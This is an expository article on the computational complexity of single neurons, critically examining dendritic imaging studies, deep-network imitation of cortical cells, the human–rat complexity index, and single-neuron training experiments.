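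Differences in species, brain area and method may explain part of this large gap, as may the fact that the mice were resting quietly while the rats moved around freely. Shared voltage also doesn't prove that the branches can't act separately. When Wong-Campos and colleagues used light to stimulate one branch, the voltage rose mainly in that branch. They concluded that the branches usually have similar voltages because they receive similar inputs, not because the cell forces their voltages to match. A puff of air on the whiskers also produced a rise in dendritic voltage, possibly an NMDA spike, that long outlasted the puff and may have helped drive the burst that followed. Their result is stronger evidence against brief sodium spikes as a routine cause of firing than against slower dendritic events.

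The clearest example of dendrites and cell body behaving differently comes from an animal that has to learn. In a study published in *Science* in July 2026, Asako Noguchi, Satoshi Terada, Attila Losonczy and colleagues imaged voltage in the dendrites of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. The cells were in CA3, another region of the hippocampus, and the mice ran through virtual environments looking for drops of water. According to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026), dendrites and cell bodies generally matched in an environment the mice knew.

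When the experimenters moved the water, the cell bodies soon adjusted, but some dendrites kept their old pattern. When they put the mice in an entirely new environment, some dendrites took up a new pattern first, and the cell body adopted it after the mouse had run through the environment repeatedly. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, adds that dendrites near the cell body followed it closely after the water moved, while those farther out lagged behind, and that the outer dendrites were also the ones that led in the new environment. During rest, dendrites that had been active together during the run were active together again.

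A point neuron cannot store a pattern that is no longer present in its output, so this finding challenges the point-neuron model more directly than a high rate of dendritic spikes does. However, the experiment does not establish the cause. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told Mesa that CA3 cells are so densely connected to one another that a dendrite which seems to compute on its own may be passing on a change that has already happened elsewhere in the network. In UT Southwestern's statement, Losonczy speaks of "dramatically increasing the brain's computational capacity", but the recordings show only that dendrites can change earlier or later than their cell body. They do not show how many independent units a cell contains or how much arithmetic it would take to imitate them.

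The number of functional subunits in a neuron may not be fixed. Makarov and colleagues describe simulations by Wybo and colleagues in which pyramidal neurons had substantially fewer subunits than branches, and in which inhibition and the balance of inputs could merge or split subunits. A cell could therefore behave almost like a point neuron for long stretches while its branches receive similar signals, and like a small network when those signals differ.

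## Measuring a neuron's complexity by the network needed to imitate it

If the number of subunits in a neuron changes with its inputs, counting them gives no stable measure of how much the cell computes. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed a measure that doesn't require dividing the neuron into subunits. They trained artificial networks to predict a neuron's spikes from the spikes arriving at its synapses, and varied the size of the networks until the predictions were good. The size of the successful network was their index of the neuron's computing power.

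### Building the imitation

Nobody can yet record all the inputs to a living neuron together with its output, so the researchers imitated a simulated neuron. They used a published compartmental model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the touch area of a rat's cortex. The model divides the cell into 639 compartments and can produce calcium spikes in the apical dendrite. The researchers gave its excitatory synapses both AMPA and NMDA receptors.

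They then stimulated synapses all over the dendrites with random spikes. They varied the average input rate during each six-second simulation, sometimes within hundredths of a second and sometimes over a whole second, to expose the cell to a wide range of conditions. At its strongest, the input matched 8,000 excitatory synapses receiving one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory ones receiving four. The cell fired about once per second on average.

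The imitator was a temporal convolutional network, which computes its output from a sliding window of past inputs. It works as follows:

1. The input is a table with one row for each synapse and one column for each recent millisecond. An entry is 1 if a spike arrived at that synapse in that millisecond, and 0 otherwise.
2. Each unit in the first layer has a filter, which is a set of weights with one for every entry in its window. The unit multiplies the entries by the weights, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple nonlinear function.
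3. Units in the second layer do the same with the recent outputs of the first layer, and so on through the remaining layers.
4. The network ends with two predictions for the current millisecond: the probability that the cell fires, and the voltage at its cell body.

During training, a program compares both predictions with what the simulated cell did and adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The researchers tested the trained networks on simulations they had not used in training.

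They first tried the method on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose workings they already knew. It had 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses. Each arriving spike raised or lowered the voltage by 5 millivolts, and the effect then decayed with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Between output spikes, the change in voltage at time t is

V(t) = Σ_i w_i Σ_k e^(−(t − t_ik) / 20 ms)

where w_i is the weight of synapse i and t_ik is the time at which its k-th spike arrived. A network with a single hidden unit, looking back 80 milliseconds, imitated this neuron almost perfectly. Training had given the unit positive weights for excitatory synapses and negative weights for inhibitory ones, and both shrank exponentially with time. By the formula, a spike that arrived 20 milliseconds ago should count for 37 percent as much as one arriving now.

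A point neuron therefore counts as one unit, as it should. The small remaining error probably comes partly from the reset after each spike, which the formula leaves out. The network receives only the incoming spikes, not the time when the neuron itself last fired.

### What a score of 0.99 means

The layer 5 cell was much harder to imitate. The researchers tried many fully connected networks, in which only the first layer takes input from earlier time steps, and none gave a good fit. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units explained 94.6 percent of the variance in the cell body's voltage and predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911.

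The AUC is the probability that the network assigns a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to a randomly chosen one in which it did not. The cell fires in only about one millisecond in every thousand, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9 percent of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) is therefore misleading when it describes the target as "99% accuracy".

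An AUC of 0.9911 means that, of the 999 silent milliseconds in an average second, the network rates about nine (999 × 0.0089) above a typical spike. To turn the ratings into predicted spikes, the researchers set the threshold so that 0.2 percent of silent milliseconds produced a false alarm, or about two per second in a cell that fires once per second.

The network's predictions are better than this score suggests. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that a prediction one millisecond late counts as both a miss and a false alarm, although for most purposes it is nearly perfect. Because the score is so strict about timing, some of the network's size may go into achieving precision that the rest of the brain does not need.

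### Removing the NMDA receptors

Beniaguev and colleagues suspected that NMDA receptors, which make neighbouring synapses interact, caused most of the difficulty of imitating the cell. They removed these receptors from the model, kept the AMPA receptors, and strengthened the input so that the cell still fired about once per second. A network with one hidden layer then imitated the cell as well as the seven-layer network had imitated the full model.

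| Simulated cell | Network | AUC | Silent milliseconds per second rated above a typical spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 hidden unit | 0.9971 | 3 |
| Layer 5, complete | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.9769 | 23 |
| Layer 5, complete | 7 layers of 128 units | 0.9911 | 9 |
| Layer 5, no NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.9913 | 9 |
| Layer 5, no NMDA receptors | 4 layers of 64 units | 0.9959 | 4 |

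The simplified cell kept its calcium channels and all its branches, so these contributed much less to the difficulty of imitating the neuron than the NMDA receptors did, at least with random input. It was still more complex than a point neuron, because a single hidden unit could not imitate it.

Removing the NMDA receptors also left synapses on the apical tuft with almost no influence on when the cell fired. Their weights in the one-layer network were close to zero, whereas some units in the network that imitated the complete cell responded mainly to the tuft. NMDA receptors therefore amplify signals from distant branches enough to affect the output, as well as making the cell's response nonlinear. Without them, fewer inputs affect the output, so the network has less to imitate.

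The last row of the table shows that the number of layers needed depends on the accuracy required. Extra layers improved the predictions even for the cell without NMDA receptors. If the researchers had required an AUC of 0.995, one layer would not have been enough for that cell, and seven would not have been enough for the complete one. If they had required only 0.97, one hidden layer would have been enough for the complete cortical neuron. The complete cell is clearly harder to imitate, but the figure of seven layers applies only to the accuracy the researchers chose.

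The researchers simulated nine NMDA synapses on a single dendritic branch of a mouse layer 2/3 cell, and a network with only four hidden units matched the resulting voltage at the cell body. One of these units responded most strongly when the synapses were active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. The network also predicted the response to regular sequences, which would almost never have appeared in its training data. Its predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the simulation, compared with 0.86 for a formula that earlier researchers had devised for the purpose. The difficulty of imitating the whole cell must therefore come largely from the number of branches and how they affect one another.

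### One neuron as a thousand

The final version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (*Neuron*, 2021), gives a range of five to eight layers instead of seven. It also reports that the network performed well on inputs far outside its training range. Beniaguev told Quanta Magazine that he had expected three or four layers to be enough.

Quanta's article popularized a different number, about 1,000 artificial neurons for one biological neuron. The researchers' own institute, ELSC, gives 600 to 900 "point neurons" in its *In the Spotlight*, which roughly matches five to seven layers of 128 units (640 to 896). Some of the published networks had 256 units per layer, and eight such layers would contain 2,048 units.

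London, one of the three researchers, told Quanta that needing 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a cell does not make the cell 1,000 times as complex, because the relationship between a network's layers and its complexity is not obvious. Neuron-count estimates are therefore not necessarily a thousand times too low. A single layer might be able to imitate the cell if wide enough, though it could need exponentially more units and much more training data.

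The number of units is also an unreliable measure of the network's size. A point neuron has one weight per synapse, while a first-layer unit has a separate weight for each synapse at every millisecond in its time window. Measured by its number of weights, the network is much larger than a thousand point neurons.

However, a convolutional network is poorly suited to imitating a neuron. A real cell carries its state, including the voltage in each branch and the condition of each channel, from one moment to the next. The network has no such memory, so at each millisecond it must reconstruct the cell's state, including when the cell last fired, from past inputs.

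One of the preprint's additional tests fits this explanation. From the model without NMDA receptors, the researchers also removed the SK channels, which open after a cell fires and make it harder to excite for a while. Both shallow and deep networks then predicted the model's spikes more accurately. Some of the depth may therefore come from the kind of network chosen rather than from the neuron.

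Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only fully connected and temporal convolutional networks, and that training might have missed a smaller network that works equally well, so they call their result an upper bound. Researchers have since imitated the same simulated cell with much smaller networks. But the bound applies only to the simulated cell at the chosen accuracy. A living neuron could require a larger network, as the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta, because the simulation may lack mechanisms that matter.

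### Human and rat neurons on one scale

In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues at the same laboratory later used the same network to imitate every cell and measured how poorly it did, rather than enlarging the network until it succeeded. Fixing the network lets cells be compared directly and avoids having to decide what counts as a good enough fit. They posted the work as a preprint in December 2024, and *PNAS* published it under a different title in July 2026.

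The network had three layers of 128 units. The researchers applied it to models of 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal cells, three per species from each of cortical layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. For each cell they ran 12,000 ten-second simulations, again with random input. They adjusted the input so that every cell averaged one spike per second, because otherwise a difference in firing rate could have looked like a difference in complexity.

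The Functional Complexity Index, or FCI, converts the resulting AUC into a number that rises as the imitation gets worse:

FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log10(100)

An AUC of 0.999 gives an FCI of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. The researchers chose these end points because scores in earlier work mostly fell between them. The FCI is half the logarithm of 1000 × (1 − AUC). Since the cells fire once per second, 1000 × (1 − AUC) is very nearly the number of silent milliseconds per second that the network scores higher than a typical spike.

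The team's scores for each cell are on the *FCI neuron TCNs* page of Hugging Face, a site where researchers share trained networks. One human layer 2/3 cell had an AUC of 0.99277. Subtracting that from 1 and multiplying by 1,000 gives 7.23. The logarithm of 7.23 is 0.86, and half of that is the cell's FCI, 0.43. For a rat layer 2/3 cell with an AUC of 0.99763, the same steps give 2.37, a logarithm of 0.375 and an FCI of 0.19.

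| | Rat cells | Human cells |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest FCI | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Mean FCI | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Highest FCI | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Silent milliseconds rated above a typical spike, at the mean FCI | 2.8 | 5.8 |

The two ranges do not overlap, and by the measure in the last row, the network made about twice as many errors on a typical human cell as on a typical rat cell. This does not mean that the human cell performs twice as much computation, because no known rule converts a fixed network's errors into the number of operations a better network would need.

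Each score also depends partly on luck in training. The researchers trained three networks for every cell, each from a different random start, and published the lowest of the three FCIs. For one rat layer 5 cell, the three runs gave 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31, and the highest equals the lowest published score for a human cell. Using the best run is reasonable, because a poor result may only mean that the training went badly. But an index that can change by 0.06 between runs is too coarse to measure small differences between cells.

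The layer 2/3 cells scored highest for complexity in the human sample, while the layer 5 cells did in the rat sample. Aizenbud and colleagues connect the human result with the expansion of layer 2/3 in the human cortex. But each group contained only three cells, and the difference between layers 2/3 and 5 in rats barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

### Why the human cells are harder to imitate

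According to the review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026), the dendrites of a human layer 2/3 cell total 11.6 millimetres in length on average, compared with 5.5 in rodents. Aizenbud and colleagues measured 58 shape features of their 24 cells and found that total dendritic area was the best single predictor of the FCI, explaining 74 percent of its variance. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81 percent. The number of such branches explained only 29 percent by itself.

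The researchers also report that 23 features together explain the FCI completely. This is expected, because a formula with 23 coefficients and a constant has 24 adjustable numbers, which is normally enough to fit any 24 scores exactly. Even the best pairs and triplets deserve some caution, because the researchers picked them from a very large number of combinations after seeing the scores.

Synapses also contributed to the difference between the species. The human models had human synapses, with larger currents and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. When the researchers gave all 24 cells rat synapses, the difference shrank but did not disappear (p = 0.022). Giving the rat cells human synapses made them harder to imitate.

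They then tested the two properties of human synapses separately. Cells with human steepness but rat-sized currents scored only slightly higher than cells with ordinary rat synapses, and so did cells with human-sized currents but rat steepness. The paper attributes the effect mainly to the stronger nonlinearity of human NMDA receptors, but these tests suggest that steepness matters little unless the currents are also large.

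The values for human synapses came from a 2018 study by Eyal and colleagues, *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*. The study also proposed the number of independent NMDA spikes as an index of complexity, and reported 25 in a human cell and 14 in a rat cell. Human cells are more complex by both indices, but the two results are not independent evidence because they rely on the same measurements of human synapses.

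Those measurements are in dispute. In 2022, Testa-Silva and colleagues reported that human layer 2/3 cells need a great deal of synaptic input to produce an NMDA spike. The laboratory's later review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, acknowledges that it is uncertain whether all human neurons have NMDA spikes. If human receptors are more like those of rats, much of the difference in FCI would disappear, leaving the part that comes from the size and shape of the cells.

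The models also left out every voltage-gated channel in the dendrites, because the researchers had too little reliable data on them. Only the cell body and the axon could produce ordinary spikes. The simulated human cells therefore lacked the unusual calcium spikes that can compute exclusive-or, and the rat cells lacked the calcium spike that the 2020 model had included. NMDA receptors were the only strong source of nonlinearity in the dendrites, so their large effect is not surprising. Adding the missing channels could widen or narrow the difference between the species.

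### Needing a deep network and being one

The Hebrew University's press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (2026), states that a single human neuron has computational capabilities "equivalent to those of a deep neural network". It gives telling cats from dogs as an example of what such cells could compute. The experiment behind it measured only how well a network could predict the cells' responses to random spikes, and did not test the cells on any task.

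In any case, the 2026 scores are weak support for the claim. The three-layer network exceeded an AUC of 0.99 in every training run on every cell, human or rat. By the standard Quanta reported for the 2021 study, three layers would therefore be enough for all 24 cells, and the human cells would not need five to eight.

That does not prove the earlier range was wrong. One of the 2026 rat cells came from the same published source as the 2020 model, and a three-layer network reached an AUC of 0.997 on it, higher than a seven-layer network had reached on the 2020 model. But the 2026 version had passive dendrites and different synapses, and its test set contained only simulations chosen to give an average of exactly one spike per second. The 2020 model received much more varied input. Because an AUC depends on the test set as well as the cell, comparing the two scores does not establish how many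 layers either cell needs.

An FCI is also meaningful only relative to the network that produced it. In the 2020 preprint, a network with a single hidden unit imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron with an AUC of 0.9971. Putting that into the formula gives an FCI of 0.23, about the same as the average rat pyramidal cell imitated by 384 units. The researchers say that the values depend on the chosen network. When they repeated some measurements with networks of two and seven layers, the cells kept nearly the same order, which supports using the index to rank cells. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, adds that a network that is too shallow or too deep can compress the differences between cells.

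The use of random input also makes it hard to treat the results as a measure of useful computation. In a working brain, many of a cell's inputs are correlated. If correlated inputs arrive close together on the same branch, they could set off local spikes more often than random ones do, making the cell harder to imitate than the experiments suggest. But a cell that receives only a few familiar patterns could be easier to imitate, because the network would not need to be right about all the others. The 2021 finding that the network also worked on unfamiliar inputs shows that it had learned more than the statistics of its training data, but not how large a network needs to be for the inputs that a cell receives in a living animal.

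The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving criticized the thousand-neuron figure in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, which St Jules (2021) started with *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* a few days after Quanta's article. Irving objected that the experiment had no control showing how many neurons it takes to imitate an artificial unit. Any two kinds of device can be inefficient at imitating each other. An artificial unit can output a precise number at every step, whereas a neuron either fires or does not, so it might take many neurons to reproduce one unit's output. The reasoning behind the headline would then imply that the artificial unit is more powerful than the neuron. Irving thought that allowing for this could easily reduce the factor of 1,000 tenfold.

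He also questioned whether the factor would hold for many neurons together. If a program imitated a large circuit as a whole, as in Moravec's method, the number of artificial units per neuron could fall, in principle to as low as one. How much of the factor would remain is unknown, because the experiments involve only one cell at a time.

Other participants returned to Bostrom's distinction between copying a cell in detail and doing its job. One wrote that an accurate description of a transistor takes three equations with 22 parameters, yet its job in a computer chip is to be on or off. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, gave the example of a falling leaf, whose exact landing place takes a lot of computation to predict.

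St Jules replied that neurons differ from leaves because changes in their synapses can make them compute different things, so some of their complexity may be usable. He still saw the experiment as weak evidence that biological neurons are more powerful than artificial ones. The experiment could have shown that one artificial unit was enough to imitate a cell, which would have nearly ruled out the idea. Kokotajlo agreed but thought the evidence very weak, because he would have expected almost anything in biology to be hard to simulate. St Jules ended by guessing that a biological neuron is about ten times as powerful as an artificial one.

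How much of its complexity a neuron can use depends on what learning can change. Much of a deep network's power comes from being able to train every layer. Beniaguev and colleagues note that in the network that imitates a neuron, learning at the cell's synapses corresponds to changing only the weights at the input. The later layers, which represent the cell's shape, channels and receptors, stay fixed. A neuron could therefore take seven layers to imitate and still be able to learn far fewer functions than a seven-layer network can. The preprint suggests testing this directly by training a simulated neuron's synapses on a real task, such as recognising handwritten digits.

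## What a single neuron can be trained to do

Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument from deep networks. If predicting a cell's behavior takes a large network, it does not follow that the cell can do what that network can do. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which cannot do what the supercomputer predicting its path can do.

To close this gap, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a neuron to classify handwritten digits. Carlsmith thought that if biological neurons could do useful tasks believed to need very large networks, that would be very strong evidence that simple models underestimate them. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised him, was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify digits. A year later, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Quanta Magazine that it was still an open question whether a neuron's complexity gives it any real computational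 advantage.

Carlsmith's condition about very large networks is easy to overlook. A neuron either fires or stays silent, so at any moment it can only sort its inputs into two groups, and a point neuron can do some sorting of this kind quite well. Measuring how much a cell's complexity adds to its computing power therefore requires finding the smallest ordinary network that can do the same job.

### Training a cell through its imitation

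Aizenbud and colleagues ran a more ambitious version of the test in *What can a neuron compute*, a June 2026 preprint. They trained a detailed model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell with a method they call TwinProp. The "twin" is a deep network that imitates the cell with millisecond precision, and "prop" refers to backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks.

Backpropagation depends on knowing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. In an artificial network, a program can work this out for all the weights in one backward pass through the layers. Doing the same by trial and error in a compartmental model would take a separate simulation for each of several thousand synapses, at every small step of learning. In his thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), Beniaguev explained how the imitating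 network gets round this problem. Suppose the cell should fire for pattern A and stay silent for pattern B. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Train a network to imitate the cell, then freeze the network's own weights.
2. Feed the patterns into the network through adjustable connections, which stand for the cell's synapses.
3. Compare the network's output with the desired one, and trace the error back through the frozen layers to the connections.
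4. Adjust the connections slightly, and repeat with more examples.
5. Give the detailed model of the cell the same connections, and test it.

Let x_a(t) be 1 if axon a fires in millisecond t and 0 otherwise, and let W_ja be the strength of its connection at location j on the dendrites. The input at that location is

u_j(t) = Σ_a W_ja x_a(t)

If E is the error in the output, each step of learning changes the strength by

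ΔW_ja = −η Σ_t (∂E/∂u_j(t)) x_a(t)

where η sets the size of the step. The derivative ∂E/∂u_j(t), which comes from the frozen network, is the amount by which slightly more input at location j at that moment would raise the error. An axon can have possible connections at many locations, and a strength of zero amounts to having no synapse there. Learning can therefore settle where on the cell an axon connects as well as how strongly.

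### Cats, dogs and parity

The trained cell classified natural images and sounds, including spoken words, much more accurately than two simpler neurons, a perceptron (a trainable point neuron) and a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In a thread about the work, the researchers said the cell told cats from dogs with about 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 55 percent for the integrate-and-fire neuron and the 50 percent expected from guessing.

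The same cell also learned exclusive-or, 10-bit parity and random Boolean functions. Harder tasks involved nonlinear events in more parts of the dendrites. When Aizenbud and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors and other voltage-dependent mechanisms, or collapsed the dendritic tree, performance dropped markedly. Training can therefore use at least some of the complexity that makes this cell hard to imitate, which the hurricane comparison had left in doubt.

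In the parity task, the cell has to fire only when an odd number of its ten inputs are on. Changing any one input reverses the correct answer, so no input counts for or against firing by itself. A perceptron can classify at most 638 of the 1,024 possible patterns correctly, or 62 percent, which it can do by firing whenever five or more inputs are on.

A small network of such units, however, can solve the problem completely. It needs ten hidden units, the first of which fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on up to ten. An output unit adds the signals of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 if the number of active inputs is odd and 0 if it is even. A cell that computes 10-bit parity therefore does the same computation as about eleven point neurons, rather than a thousand.

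The result for cats and dogs is harder to interpret because a model visual system processed the pictures before they reached the cell, and this contributed to the 80 percent accuracy. The cell's advantage over the simpler neurons is better evidence of what the cell can compute than its accuracy is, provided that they all received the same inputs and were equally well trained.

### A dendritic tree against an ordinary network

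Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, compared a model neuron with artificial networks of the same size. (MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits.) It was much more abstract than a compartmental model. Pixels entered at the tips of a branching tree, and a simple nonlinear unit at each fork combined two signals into one, until a single signal reached the cell body. For an image of 1,024 pixels, the tree had 1,023 forks and 2,047 adjustable weights.

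For each of seven collections of images, the researchers chose the two categories that a linear classifier separated least accurately. They compared the tree with that classifier, which stood in for a point neuron, and with a dense network, in which every hidden unit receives every pixel. The dense network had only two hidden units and one output unit, which gave it about as many weights as the tree. They also compared a neuron with 32 identical trees, all receiving the same image, with a dense network with 64 hidden units. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly in five of the seven tasks.

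| Task | Linear classifier | One tree | 2 hidden units | 32 trees | 64 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 5 | 87.5 | 92.2 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Letters E and H | 58.2 | 85.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 67.5 | 79.0 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 52.5 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 56.5 |
| House numbers 5 and 6 | 51.9 | 58.1 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 77.9 |

The tree beat the linear classifier in all five tasks, and Jones and Kording concluded that popular neuron models may severely underestimate what a neuron can compute. But three artificial units with the same number of weights did better than a tree with more than a thousand forks on the digits, the letters and the clothes, and about as well on the other two tasks. Repeating the tree 32 times brought it roughly level, in most tasks, with a dense network of 65 units that had the same number of weights.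 The repeated tree needed 32,768 synapses, several times as many as most estimates give a typical cell. Electron microscope studies that the paper cites suggest that an axon makes about four synapses on each cell it contacts.

The table suggests that what a cell can learn depends more on its number of adjustable synapses than on how they connect. Neuron-count estimates already include computation for each synapse, so they may underestimate a neuron's computing power by less than a comparison between one cell and one artificial unit would imply.

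The margin over the linear classifier is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers fitted that classifier by linear discriminant analysis, which does badly when there are about as many pixels as training images. They divided the training images among ten trials, which left only about a thousand digits for each. The classifier scored 58 percent at telling E from H, while three artificial units reach 98 percent. Its low score probably reflects a poor fit more than a limit on what weighted sums can do.

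The digit results also show a weakness in the test proposed in 2020. Even this poorly fitted point neuron could tell a 3 from a 5 nearly nine times in ten, so we would learn little about a real neuron's dendrites if it could do the same. Neither the trees nor the dense networks did much better than chance at telling cats from dogs using raw pixels. The trained layer 5 cell's 80 percent accuracy came from a different model and different images, but the contrast suggests that much of that accuracy was due to the earlier visual processing.

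The trees' weights could be negative at every fork. Jones and Kording note that the electrical coupling between neighbouring stretches of dendrite can only be positive, so the trees were more flexible than real dendrites in this respect. However, the test may have understated the trees' ability, since the order of the pixels affected the scores and nobody knows what arrangement of inputs would suit a real cell.

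### The limits of what a tree can learn

Random Boolean functions are a purer test because they contain no pattern for a learner to exploit. Such a function takes n inputs, each on or off, and a coin toss decides the correct output for each of the 2^n possible combinations. The learner has to get every output right. Each extra input doubles the number of outputs, so the number of adjustable weights needed to store them must roughly double too.

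In *Bounds on the computational complexity of neurons due to dendritic morphology*, a 2025 conference paper, Anamika Agrawal and Michael Buice found that model dendritic trees could learn most random functions up to a critical number of inputs, but not beyond it. The cutoff was sharp, and the overall size of the tree predicted it best. In an earlier abstract, they put the cutoff at roughly six inputs.

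A perceptron reaches the same kind of limit with fewer inputs. It can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two inputs, but it fails on most functions from three inputs onwards, computing 104 of the 256 functions of three and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. At six inputs, it can compute about one function in a trillion. A tree that can learn most six-input functions is far more capable by that count, but its advantage in how much it can memorise is about tenfold, because a truth table has 64 rows for six inputs and eight for three.

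The layer 5 cell's success with 10-bit parity is consistent with the limit of six inputs. Parity follows a short rule, but the cell would have to memorise 1,024 separate answers to compute almost any other function of ten inputs. The trained cell also has thousands of synapses, and a larger tree has a higher limit.

The shape of a dendritic tree, as well as its size, affects what it can learn. Agrawal and Buice compared trees resembling the basal and apical dendrites of pyramidal cells, and each kind could learn some functions that the other could not. The basal-like trees were more likely to learn a given function, while the apical-like trees were quicker to retrain for a new one.

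Physicists have calculated a related limit for cells that must memorise a list of random patterns, with a desired response to each. A perceptron with N unrestricted weights can store about 2N of them. For a two-layer neuron with K dendritic subunits, according to Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Dendritic Nonlinearities on the Computational Capabilities of Neurons*, the maximum grows as

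P = α(K) × N, with α(K) proportional to √(ln K)

This growth is very slow. Going from 10 subunits to 1,000 multiplies the capacity by only √3, or about 1.7, if the number of synapses stays the same. Even this gain holds only if each subunit switches abruptly between two outputs. Lauditi and colleagues then studied a more realistic neuron, with gentler nonlinearities and synapses that cannot change sign, and found that dendrites still helped it learn more patterns and learn them faster.

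### Learning from signals within the cell

TwinProp trains a modeled neuron by sending errors backwards through a deep network that imitates it, and no living cell is known to train itself this way. The method can therefore show that a good set of synapses exists, but not that a living neuron could find it. How well a neuron performs after training depends heavily on the learning rule. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a detailed layer 5 model with the ordinary perceptron rule, which takes no account of dendritic nonlinearities. The modeled cell performed about as well as an ordinary perceptron.

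Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, derived a rule that a cell might be able to follow. They used a compartmental model of a mouse layer 2/3 cell with 1,000 synapses placed randomly on its dendrites. They worked out equations for how each synapse affects the voltage at the cell body, then found that two quantities available at the synapse could replace almost all of this calculation: how long before the output spike the synapse was active, and the local voltage when the spike occurred. The cell still needs a "supervisor" elsewhere in the brain to signal whether firing was correct.

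The cell had to fire for a green triangle and an orange square, but not for a green square or an orange triangle. As with exclusive-or, no weighted sum compared with a threshold can do this. The first two shapes contain the same four features as the other two, so the weighted sums for each group add up to the same total. To solve the task, that total would have to be at least twice the threshold for the first group and less than twice the threshold for the second, which is impossible.

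A neuron with dendrites can solve this task even if the dendrites are entirely passive. Suppose the inputs for green and square connect to one branch, and those for orange and triangle to another. Inputs that share a passive branch weaken each other, so the two forbidden pairs produce a smaller response than the two correct ones, whose inputs arrive on separate branches. *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* (Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin, 2013) had shown that this weakening is enough to let a neuron compute functions that a weighted sum cannot.

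In the simulations of Bicknell and Häusser, the cell with normal NMDA receptors got 81 percent of its responses right, and a passive version got 78 percent. A point neuron, with all its synapses at the cell body, got 53 percent, about what guessing would give. NMDA receptors were therefore hardly necessary for this task, although they made the cell more resistant to noise. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the point neuron, which with suitable weights could get three of the four combinations right and score up to 75 percent. It scored lower partly because the learning rule keeps changing the weights when no perfect solution exists.

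So far the inputs had differed only in firing rate. When the researchers also varied their timing, dendrites lost most of their advantage. The harder version of the task had seven colours and seven shapes, with a randomly assigned correct response for each of the 49 pairs.

| Input | Active dendrites | Passive dendrites | Point neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rates only | 73% | 72% | 62% |
| Bursts of about 50 milliseconds at set times | 90% | 91% | 89% |
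| Single spikes at set times | 70% | 71% | 72% |

The point neuron learned weights that made its responses peak at the same moment for a correct pair and at different moments for a wrong pair. It could do this because its voltage takes time to rise and fall, as in a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Bicknell and Häusser report that dendrites become useful again when the task approaches the limits of what this strategy can do. But how much dendrites add depends heavily on the form of a cell's inputs, and nobody knows that form for most cells in the cortex.

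Other simulations suggest that more than one type of neuron can learn such combinations, and with more than one learning rule. In *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities*, Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues (2025) solved the same kind of problem in a model of a neuron from the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Their rule used only calcium levels at the synapse and a reward signal.

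### Whether brains use neurons this way

All of these cells were simulated, and the fact that an optimiser can exploit a cell's complexity does not prove that evolution or learning does. In the forum discussion *It's possible much of that supposed additional complexity isn't useful*, one contributor thinks that the algorithms behind human intelligence must consist of specific, legible operations, which would be unlikely to correspond to everything in a neuron's response. The contributor favours an account in which dendrites compute simple ANDs and ORs, and probably do other things too. Exclusive-or and feature binding would fit that account easily, but random Boolean functions would not.

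A study by Xu Ninglong and colleagues, published in *Science* in October 2026, gives some evidence from living animals. According to a Chinese news report, 太原新闻网's *新研究发现单个神经元即可完成高级认知计算* (2026), the researchers trained mice to classify sounds as high or low. The boundary between the two moved without warning, so the mice had to infer the current rule from their rewards. During the task, the researchers imaged the apical dendrites and cell bodies of the same neurons. The dendrites carried information about the inferred rule, the cell bodies carried information about the sound, and the two combined nonlinearly to produce a signal for the animal's choice. When the researchers silenced the dendrites with light, the choice signal at the cell body became much weaker.

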